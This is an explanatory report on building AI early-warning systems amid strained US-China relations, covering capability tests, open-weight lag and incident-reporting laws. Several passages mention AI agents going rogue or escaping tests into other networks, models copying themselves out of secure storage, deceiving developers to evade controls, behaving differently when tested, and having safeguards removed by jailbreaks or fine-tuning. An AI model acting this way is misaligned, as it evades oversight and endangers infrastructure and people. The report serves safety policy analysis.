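# Early warning of AI risks and coordinated response when great-power cooperation is weak

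## What an early-warning system for AI risk has to do

An early-warning system for AI risk is a set of arrangements for detecting signs of harm from artificial intelligence, assessing them and passing on warnings early enough for a response. Parts of such a system exist, but nobody has connected them. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, some laws require them to tell a regulator when something has gone badly wrong, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The two countries, whose companies build most frontier models (the most capable models of their day), are rivals and reluctant to reveal much to each other.

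### Four parts, and how the chain breaks

Disaster planners worked on the general problem long before AI posed it. UNDRR's *Early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, names four parts that have to work together. Carried over to AI they look roughly like this:

- Knowledge of the risk, which planners build up beforehand from data and assessments. Someone has to know which harms an AI model could plausibly cause, by what route, and who would suffer them.
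- Monitoring. Someone has to watch for the signs, through tests of new models, records of how people use them, and reports of accidents.
- Communication of the warning. UNDRR asks for an official source and for warnings that are timely, accurate and "actionable", meaning that the recipient can do something with them.
- Capacity to respond. The recipient needs staff, legal powers and a plan, for instance for shutting down servers or patching software.

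If one part fails, or the parts are badly coordinated, the whole system can fail with it, according to UNDRR.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 is the standard example. According to the *Updated Timeline* from NOAA, the US agency that runs the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, the earthquake struck off Sumatra at 2:59 p.m. Hawaii time on 25 December. Signals from Australian stations set off the centre's alarm at 3:07, and at 3:14 staff sent a bulletin telling members of the Pacific warning system that they faced no tsunami threat. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* that within an hour of the quake the centre alerted members to a possible wave near the epicentre. Indonesia and Australia were members and received the alert. India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives were not, and the head of the US weather service said his staff had no contacts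 for them. The wave took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka.

The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 230,000 people. Koellermeier's *Indian Ocean Tsunami Fuels Completion of NOAA Tsunami Warning System* blames the lack of any warning system and of public education, so several safeguards were missing at once. Staff in Hawaii improvised by going through the US State Department to alert countries in East Africa well before the wave arrived, which may have saved thousands of lives, according to the National Weather Service's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004*. East Africa was far enough away for a few phone calls between officials to make up for the lack of a contact list. The wave reached northern Sumatra within about half an hour, too soon for such calls to make up for it there.

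Those two coasts differed in lead time, the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. A seismometer reading in Hawaii gave a fisherman in Sri Lanka no lead time because he could not use it.

### Incidents, near misses and standing conditions

A warning system also needs an agreed definition of what it warns of. The most widely used one comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not.

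A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but was narrowly averted. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, so a rule for companies to report incidents that defines incidents by harm done will not cover near misses unless it includes them separately.

Some harm occurs without an event to report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, use the term "standing condition" for continuing, low-level harm across a large population, with no clear start and no point at which anyone could declare it over. The OECD wording covers part of this, since it allows for a "series of events" and for small incidents that add up to a serious one, but it still depends on there being events to count.

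Experts and officials took more than 18 months to agree on these definitions, and deliberately left each jurisdiction to decide how much of them to adopt, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. China is not an OECD member. When American and Chinese officials were preparing talks on AI in the summer of 2026, the consultant Paul Triolo told Quartz (2026) that he expected them to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model. Even this modest goal matters, because two governments that mean different things by "incident" will misunderstand each other's messages.

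### The harms to be warned of

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes the nearest thing to a common list of AI risks, which is in the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should assess four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. By January 2026 most large Western developers had signed. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had endorsed the code. The list omits military AI, so an early-warning system has to add it.

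An AI-enabled cyberattack probably leaves the least time to respond. A model that can find and exploit software flaws lets an attacker hit many targets at once, and every country that runs the same software has the same flaws. The US and Chinese governments both worry about attacks on targets such as power grids and financial systems, according to Quartz.

Help with biological or chemical weapons should leave more time, because someone who gets instructions from a model still has to find materials and make the weapon work. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may notice a model helping a user with a weapon but be unable to see what the user does next. The police may find the laboratory without knowing about the conversation. Since neither has all the evidence, a scheme that requires reports only after harm is confirmed can waste all the lead time.

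Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and its operators cannot promptly stop it. On 22 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) "going rogue", according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. By then, companies had disclosed several such cases from that year.

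Military AI systems can do damage by malfunctioning or when the other side misreads what they are doing. Bruun and colleagues summarise a 2025 UN report in which states raised concerns about shorter time for targeting decisions, loss of human control over force, and miscalculation that leads to unintended escalation. Civilian warning schemes are likely to miss all of these risks. Gomez and colleagues tested ten cases against a set of criteria for international alerts. The criteria excluded the military targeting case early because they follow existing regulation in exempting military uses.

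An early-warning system also has to detect slow harm spread over whole populations. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They also cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models, which found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither figure proves that a chatbot caused anything, because people in distress also use chatbots. The two companies measured different things, so their figures can't be added together. Since this kind of harm has already begun, lead time here means early notice that it is getting worse.

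### Why AI is harder to watch than a bomb test or an epidemic

Outsiders have much less evidence to help them detect AI risks than they have for nuclear tests or epidemics. Seismometers in other countries record the shock from a nuclear test whether or not the testing state admits to it. When an epidemic fills hospitals, a competent laboratory anywhere can identify the pathogen.

Private companies hold most of the evidence, including test results, usage logs and the models themselves. The public knows the figures for distressed ChatGPT users because OpenAI chose to publish them. A health ministry can send inspectors to a clinic, but a foreign government has no comparable access to a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou short of espionage.

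There is often no physical signature either. Satellite images can show a large data centre and help estimate how much power it draws, but they can't show whether a model being trained there is good at chemistry homework or nerve agents, and the same model may well be good at both.

Copies of a model also spread fast. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief or a customer can move it across a border as quickly as the files can be transferred. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Models already move between the United States and China. Microsoft offered customers the R1 model of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as the state-run Global Times noted in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

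The last difficulty, and the one that worries diplomats most, is that a fault can look like an attack. Suppose an AI agent on an American company's servers breaks out of a test and gets into a Chinese power company's network. The Chinese defenders see a skilled intrusion from American addresses, with no human to question. In the first hours, when a government decides how to react, an accident and an operation by US intelligence could leave very similar traces. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with Beijing, said one purpose of the talks was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", in remarks carried by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

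AI is easier to monitor than a disease in one respect. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can log every request, which is far better data than any health ministry has on who infected whom. But only a few organizations hold this data, and they have commercial and national reasons not to share it.

### Strained relations and renewed talks

The older arrangements that great powers used to warn and check on each other have weakened. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal. The WHO administers the International Health Regulations, which require states to report even a single case of smallpox or of a new human influenza. Gomez and colleagues treat those rules as their clearest precedent for AI. Anyone proposing an AI version run by a similar world body now has to explain why the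 United States would join.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, ending its limits and inspection provisions, though inspectors had made no visits since 2020. Trump wants a three-way successor, but China, which has a much smaller arsenal, is resisting, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). If Blinova's (2026) article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, is accurate, the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. A shared statement is useful, but it provides no means of verification.

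Trade restrictions cause much of the strain between the United States and China over AI, and they have been both loosened and tightened. Washington restricts exports of some advanced AI chips to China. The Global Times reports that the US Commerce Department has reviewed licences for certain of those chips case by case since January 2026, subject to conditions, but that in October the government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, citing data security and supply-chain risks. In July, Quartz reported that the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to their own best models. Each side already treats the other's models as a security problem, so if a company finds a dangerous flaw in its model, its government may regard that information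 as secret.

The two governments also disagree about where international rules should come from, and whether there should be any. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, as Bruun and colleagues recount. That December, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that 167 states supported. The resolution's main practical result was three days of informal discussion. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

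Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the United States supports international dialogue on new technologies so long as it does not turn into global governance, as MeriTalk reported in *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. That position could allow countries to exchange warnings, but not to set up an inspectorate.

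A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 28 September that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position is friendlier than Washington's, but it commits China to less than it may seem, because everyone must first agree on a UN framework and Washington is refusing to have one. That same month, more than 20 leaders backed a Norwegian and Finnish call for mandatory independent testing of new models and international reporting of safety incidents, but China did not sign, as The Irish Times noted in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

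Despite this, the United States and China had more direct contact on AI in 2026 than in 2025. At their May summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI, the first under Trump. Quartz reported that the Chinese side wanted the talks to be technical rather than political. The two sides agreed on the incident channel at the September summit. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen the following week, and The Straits Times expected a fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

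Asked about AI after the September summit, Trump said that they had not spent much time on it and that "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times. A warning system can work despite that reluctance, up to a point. A government can tell a rival that an agent has got loose on the rival's networks without explaining how the agent was built, although the rival will certainly ask for that information.

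## Capability tests and trends that warn before harm

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, usually something dangerous. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas a good test can reveal a danger while the model is still in the laboratory, or while the dangerous model is still a year away. For that, somebody has to turn test scores into a forecast, in roughly five steps:

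1. Choose a dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network, and build a harmless copy of it.
2. Give the copy to one model after another under the same conditions.
3. Fit a trend to the results of the best models at each date.
4. Set a threshold, meaning the level of ability at which governments or companies would need new defences.
5. Work out when the trend will reach the threshold.

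By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published frameworks describing the tests they would run and the safeguards they would add as their models improved, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Setting the thresholds for adding those safeguards is probably the hardest step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be difficult to set and evaluate. Part of the difficulty is that a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break into it, so a company that restricts the model takes a tool away from both groups.

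Some dangerous abilities have no threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic's main safety policy has none for offensive cyber operations, even though cyber changed the company's risk report that month more than anything else did.

One sensible design uses two thresholds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses frontier models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory's framework sets a yellow line for each risk as an early warning, and a red line at which developers should suspend the model's development or release. The gap between the lines is meant to give developers time to act.

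A threshold set in test scores also has to correspond to a level of risk in the real world. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyber risk that use an AI system's benchmark scores to estimate how much it helps attackers. So far, few attacks by AI agents have been documented well enough to check such estimates, so a threshold remains partly a judgement about how much risk is too much.

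### The British cyber measurements

The best public example of at least the first three of the five steps comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023. AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its longest-running trend is in hacking.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains how AISI measures the cyber capability of AI models. In each of its "narrow" tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system, for example by attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates each model's time horizon, the length of task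 that the model completes 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April and far exceeded both trends. AISI said it could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

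The 4.7-month estimate is fairly robust for the period before April. If AISI leaves out any one model, the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculates from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks.

The scale is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI lifted its limit on how much text a model could process per task.

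Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that should have taken almost two years, and at 8 months, more than three. Mythos Preview arrived about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. This rough comparison is a bit unfair, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at hacking and six tasks is a small sample. Even so, someone who planned around the trend in autumn 2025 could easily have been wrong by most of a year.

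AISI also runs longer tests called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold and must carry out 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

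That second result suggests that testing each model once is not enough. Anthropic had improved the model without changing its name, and the improvement was large enough for AISI to change its view of what frontier models could do.

The ranges have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A bank with a round-the-clock security team is therefore a much harder target than "The Last Ones", but a small hospital where one person looks after all the computers may not be much harder.

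### How much lead time is left

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the remaining lead time follows from a short formula:

**lead time left = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level) − time to test, agree and prepare**

The logarithm is the number of doublings between today's models and the threshold. Multiplying by the doubling time converts this to months. The last term subtracts the months people need to act on the warning.

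Suppose a warning comes when models are at a quarter of the threshold level. They are two doublings away, so at 4.7 months per doubling they will reach it in 9.4 months. If testers then need 2 months to confirm the result, governments need 3 months to agree on what it means, and companies need 6 months to patch their software, the response takes 11 months and finishes 1.6 months too late.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With the same 11 months of work, AISI's estimates give:

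| Doubling time | Months until models reach the threshold | Lead time left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (estimate of November 2025) | 16 | 5 months |
| 5.0 months (upper end after leaving out one model) | 10 | −1 month |
| 4.7 months (estimate of February 2026) | 9.4 | −1.6 months |
| 4.1 months (lower end after leaving out one model) | 8.2 | −2.8 months |

AISI's revision between November and February would have turned a warning with time to spare into a late one, even with no change in the models' abilities. A sudden jump like the one in April is worse, because a model that lands one doubling above the trend removes 4.7 months of warning at once.

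The lost time can be recovered by warning earlier or by shortening the work. With a 4.7-month doubling time and 11 months of work, the warning has to go out when models reach about a fifth of the threshold instead of a quarter, which would cause more false alarms. Of the 11 months, the three for agreement are the most likely to stretch when the governments concerned distrust each other's tests. But a government doesn't have to wait for agreement. It can start patching at home as soon as its own testers are sure, and keep negotiating in the meantime. In the example, the response would then be 1.4 months early instead of 1.6 months late.

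Acting alone works against cyber threats because a country that patches its own software is safer whether or not its rival does the same. It works much less well against a danger that one careless developer could create for everybody, such as an AI agent that escapes and copies itself, because domestic preparation doesn't stop the developer from building it.

### The open-weight window

How well a developer can respond depends heavily on whether the first model to cross the threshold is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model, which runs only on the company's own servers, can block accounts or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, and users can remove its safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data) (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

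So far, open-weight models have lagged behind closed ones, which gives defenders advance notice. If a closed model can break into a certain kind of network today, an open-weight model will probably be able to do it some months from now. Defenders can predict this from a capability that already exists, without relying on a trend line drawn through six tasks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The paper used 70 narrow tasks, from those suited to a data analyst with no security training to those needing ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts per task.

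GLM-5.2 did about as well on those tasks as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model five months older. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse on that attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model in cyber. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks to test on.

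In the illustrative case, attackers who depend on open weights get the dangerous ability 4 to 7 months after the closed model does. The warning that was 1.6 months late therefore comes 2.4 to 5.4 months early against them. It is still late against anyone who steals the closed model or bypasses its safeguards.

AISI cautions that its comparison covers closed models released up to February 2026 and does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they did so on the same schedule, open models would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported AISI's view that open models could "soon" have similar cyber capabilities. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly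 shorter. The results cover only hacking, so they don't show how much warning time there would be in biology or chemistry.

Other testers got somewhat different results for GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models on tests of investigating attacks and finding software flaws. These results disagree less than they seem to, because finding a flaw is a shorter task than a 32-step attack, and AISI also found the open models closest to the frontier on short tasks.

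Graphistry also suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the suspicion is right, selling access to a closed model helps competitors catch up with it, and the length of the window depends partly on how well American companies stop others from collecting their models' outputs.

Rankings since July suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models fluctuates. Chan and Castillo (2026) report in *China narrows AI gap as US debates risks* that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on a general index of model intelligence shortly after its release in July, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models. The index doesn't test cyber ability, and AISI was waiting for Moonshot to publish K3's weights before testing it. Qian writes in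 *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that benchmarks of general ability always put China months behind.

Qian complains that people in Washington treat the lag of Chinese systems as an American lead in a race, and that no lead ever seems large enough for them. The lag has a more modest use in early warning, where it can also mislead. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging the risk from Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are. That seems right, because an attacker with a capable model can threaten a water company even if a better model exists in California.

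Defenders can do a fair amount in four to seven months. Those with access to the best closed models can run them on their own software and fix the flaws they find before attackers have a comparable tool. Others can at least get basic security in order, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends, and add AI to their defences where they can get it. Access is uneven even among governments, as the release of Mythos Preview showed. And a four-month window is shorter than the six months of patching in the example above, so defenders who wait until a closed model has been used to demonstrate the danger will not always finish in time.

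Price also matters. A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with the American model Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. V4-Pro is clearly the weakest of the three at hacking, but the attacker needs only one of those runs to succeed.

### A Chinese monitor of Chinese and American models

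All of these figures come from Western testers, and officials in Beijing may not want to rely on a British institute's judgment of how dangerous a Chinese model is. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs the same tests on Chinese and Western models through its monitoring platform.

Its first report, which Concordia AI summarised in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform tracks four risks: cyber offence, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each risk, a model gets a capability score, for knowledge and skills that could do damage, and a safety score, for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). A Risk Index reflects both scores, so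 a model with high capability and weak safeguards scores badly.

Over the preceding year, the highest index on record rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Developers in the same country followed different trends. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell on the three misuse risks. One American and one Chinese developer stood out for steep increases, xAI's Grok on loss of control and Tencent's Hunyuan on biology.

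The separate scores are more informative than the index. In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. A developer can fix weak refusals with more training, at least while the model stays on the developer's servers. Developers can't easily remove a model's knowledge of biology, so the capability score better predicts what people will be able to get from the model once someone removes the safeguards.

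In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August the newsletter reported that the indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Because the platform had just changed, that increase is not directly comparable with the 31% and 38% of the year before.

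The platform has some weaknesses as an early warning. It relies heavily on public benchmarks, which developers can train on, deliberately or not. Some of these benchmarks test knowledge about cyberattacks or chemical weapons rather than the ability to carry out an attack. The index also has no natural unit, so a 31% rise can't be translated into what an attacker could do. AISI's measure, hours of expert work, is crude, but one can at least ask what an attacker could do in 20 hours.

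The platform is valuable mainly because Chinese developers publish so few safety results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%. Only nine of those 31 had results out by launch day. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, which reported the count, notes that the companies may have run tests privately and that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

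Open weights make up for some of this silence. Anyone, including the American and British governments, can download GLM-5.2 and test it without cooperation from Z.ai or Beijing. A model whose weights are public cannot be recalled, but for the same reason it is the easiest kind for a rival to inspect. Chinese testers have a harder time testing the best American models because they depend on whatever access the companies will sell or grant.

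### Where the tests fail

Once models succeed at nearly everything in a test, its scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, and the trend line ends where people most want to know what comes next. AISI gets a usable time horizon from its narrow tasks only by restricting how much text each model may process. Without that limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon. METR said in May 2026 that its own time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Anthropic has the same problem with its best task-based tests of whether a model can automate AI research, according to rud.is.

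A test that models have maxed out still gives some warning, because it shows that they have reached at least the level of its hardest task. But the "present level" in the formula is then unknown, and so is the lead time. AISI is building harder ranges, some with active defences. This is slow work because someone has to design each long task and ideally find experts willing to spend days on it, while the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every few months.

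The time horizons also understate what models can do for a well-funded attacker. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) so that it can compare models from different years, but such an attacker would use more. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that the newest models would probably do better with still more. The ranges have no defenders, however, so their results overstate what models could do against a defended network, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

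The gap is worse before any outsider sees a model. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. Staff were already using this "Model 2" heavily to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic called the model a noticeable improvement, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview.

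Outsiders learned about Model 2 from a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months. An ability that doubles every 4.7 months will more than double between reports published six months apart, so a trend based on released models will lag behind the frontier. The gap also matters directly for safety, because an agent can get out of control during internal use as well as after release. AISI's work on Mythos Preview before its deployment shows that outsiders can test models earlier when the developer agrees.

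Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so testing may miss a dangerous ability, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI on the report of the same name.

Finally, a capability test covers only the dangers that somebody thought to build a task for. Testers can't simulate several hundred million people confiding in a chatbot for a year, and a model's score on hacking puzzles doesn't predict how that will affect them. A test of one agent in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) also reveals little about what a thousand agents would do on the open internet with a badly written instruction. For harms like these, the first usable evidence will usually be a report that something has already started to go wrong.

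## Reports of incidents that have already happened

When an AI system does damage, the victim or the company that runs the system usually knows first. A public authority finds out only if one of them reports it or a journalist covers it. Several laws now require companies to report, and most involve roughly the same steps. Staff notice something odd, work out whether their model played a part, decide whether the event meets the legal definition, and send a short first report within a set number of days. A fuller explanation follows weeks later. The deadline usually runs from when the company realises that something reportable has happened, so a report due within two days can still arrive two months after the event.

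### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act contains one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid.

The duty for the most capable models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Developers must tell the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, about serious incidents "without undue delay", in the wording that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes from the law. The Code of Practice turns that phrase into days. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer that has signed the code must send its first report within:

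- 2 days, if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks, theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of secure storage
- 10 days, for a death
- 15 days, for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

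A report requires only a reasonable suspicion that the company's model caused the incident. The first report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. That recommendation makes the report useful as a warning because officials can act on it before the investigation is finished. The root cause analysis can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

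Near misses get much less attention. Under the code, a company is asked for data on them only as part of a report on a serious incident, when it sees a pattern that might be connected. It doesn't have to tell the AI Office about a near miss that has no link to a serious incident.

A developer that refuses to sign the voluntary code must still report serious incidents without undue delay, though it can argue about what that means. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission published a standard form in November 2025. According to act legal, filling in the form does not count as admitting wrongdoing,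 which should reassure some company lawyers.

For high-risk systems, the report goes to the market surveillance authority (the product-safety regulator) of the country where the incident occurred. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* are similar: 2 days for an infrastructure incident or a violation affecting people in several countries, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other incidents. The authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within 7 days. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus sends some reports to the AI Office instead, mainly when one company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

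The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets this reporting duty and lists creating an "early warning system" as one of its aims. Indirect harm counts, so if software misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, the software is a cause. Disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, for instance because someone must rebuild a substation or because patient records are permanently lost. Engineers often won't know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible, but the draft tells them to file an initial report anyway. A provider must also inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could spoil the evidence, such as by overwriting log files.

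The reporting duty in Article 73 does not apply yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Latvian central bank. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and those sections include the rules that make a system "high-risk". Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the reporting duty applies to no one until those rules take effect. If an AI tool helped to knock out a European power station in December 2026, the operator might have to report it under the EU's cybersecurity rules, but the AI supplier would not have to report it under Article 73.

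### How American and Chinese rules compare

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the office is to publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

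New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers have amended it to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315.

China's nearest equivalent is in its cybersecurity law. National measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, require network operators to report serious incidents whatever the cause, so an attack by an AI agent falls under the same rule as an attack by a person. Separate rules from 2023 address a different kind of problem by requiring providers of generative AI services to tell the authorities when they find illegal content.

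| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | First report due | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks, in which the model played a part | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by severity | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
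| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, breach of rights laws | 2, 10 or 15 days, by severity | National regulator or AI Office | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
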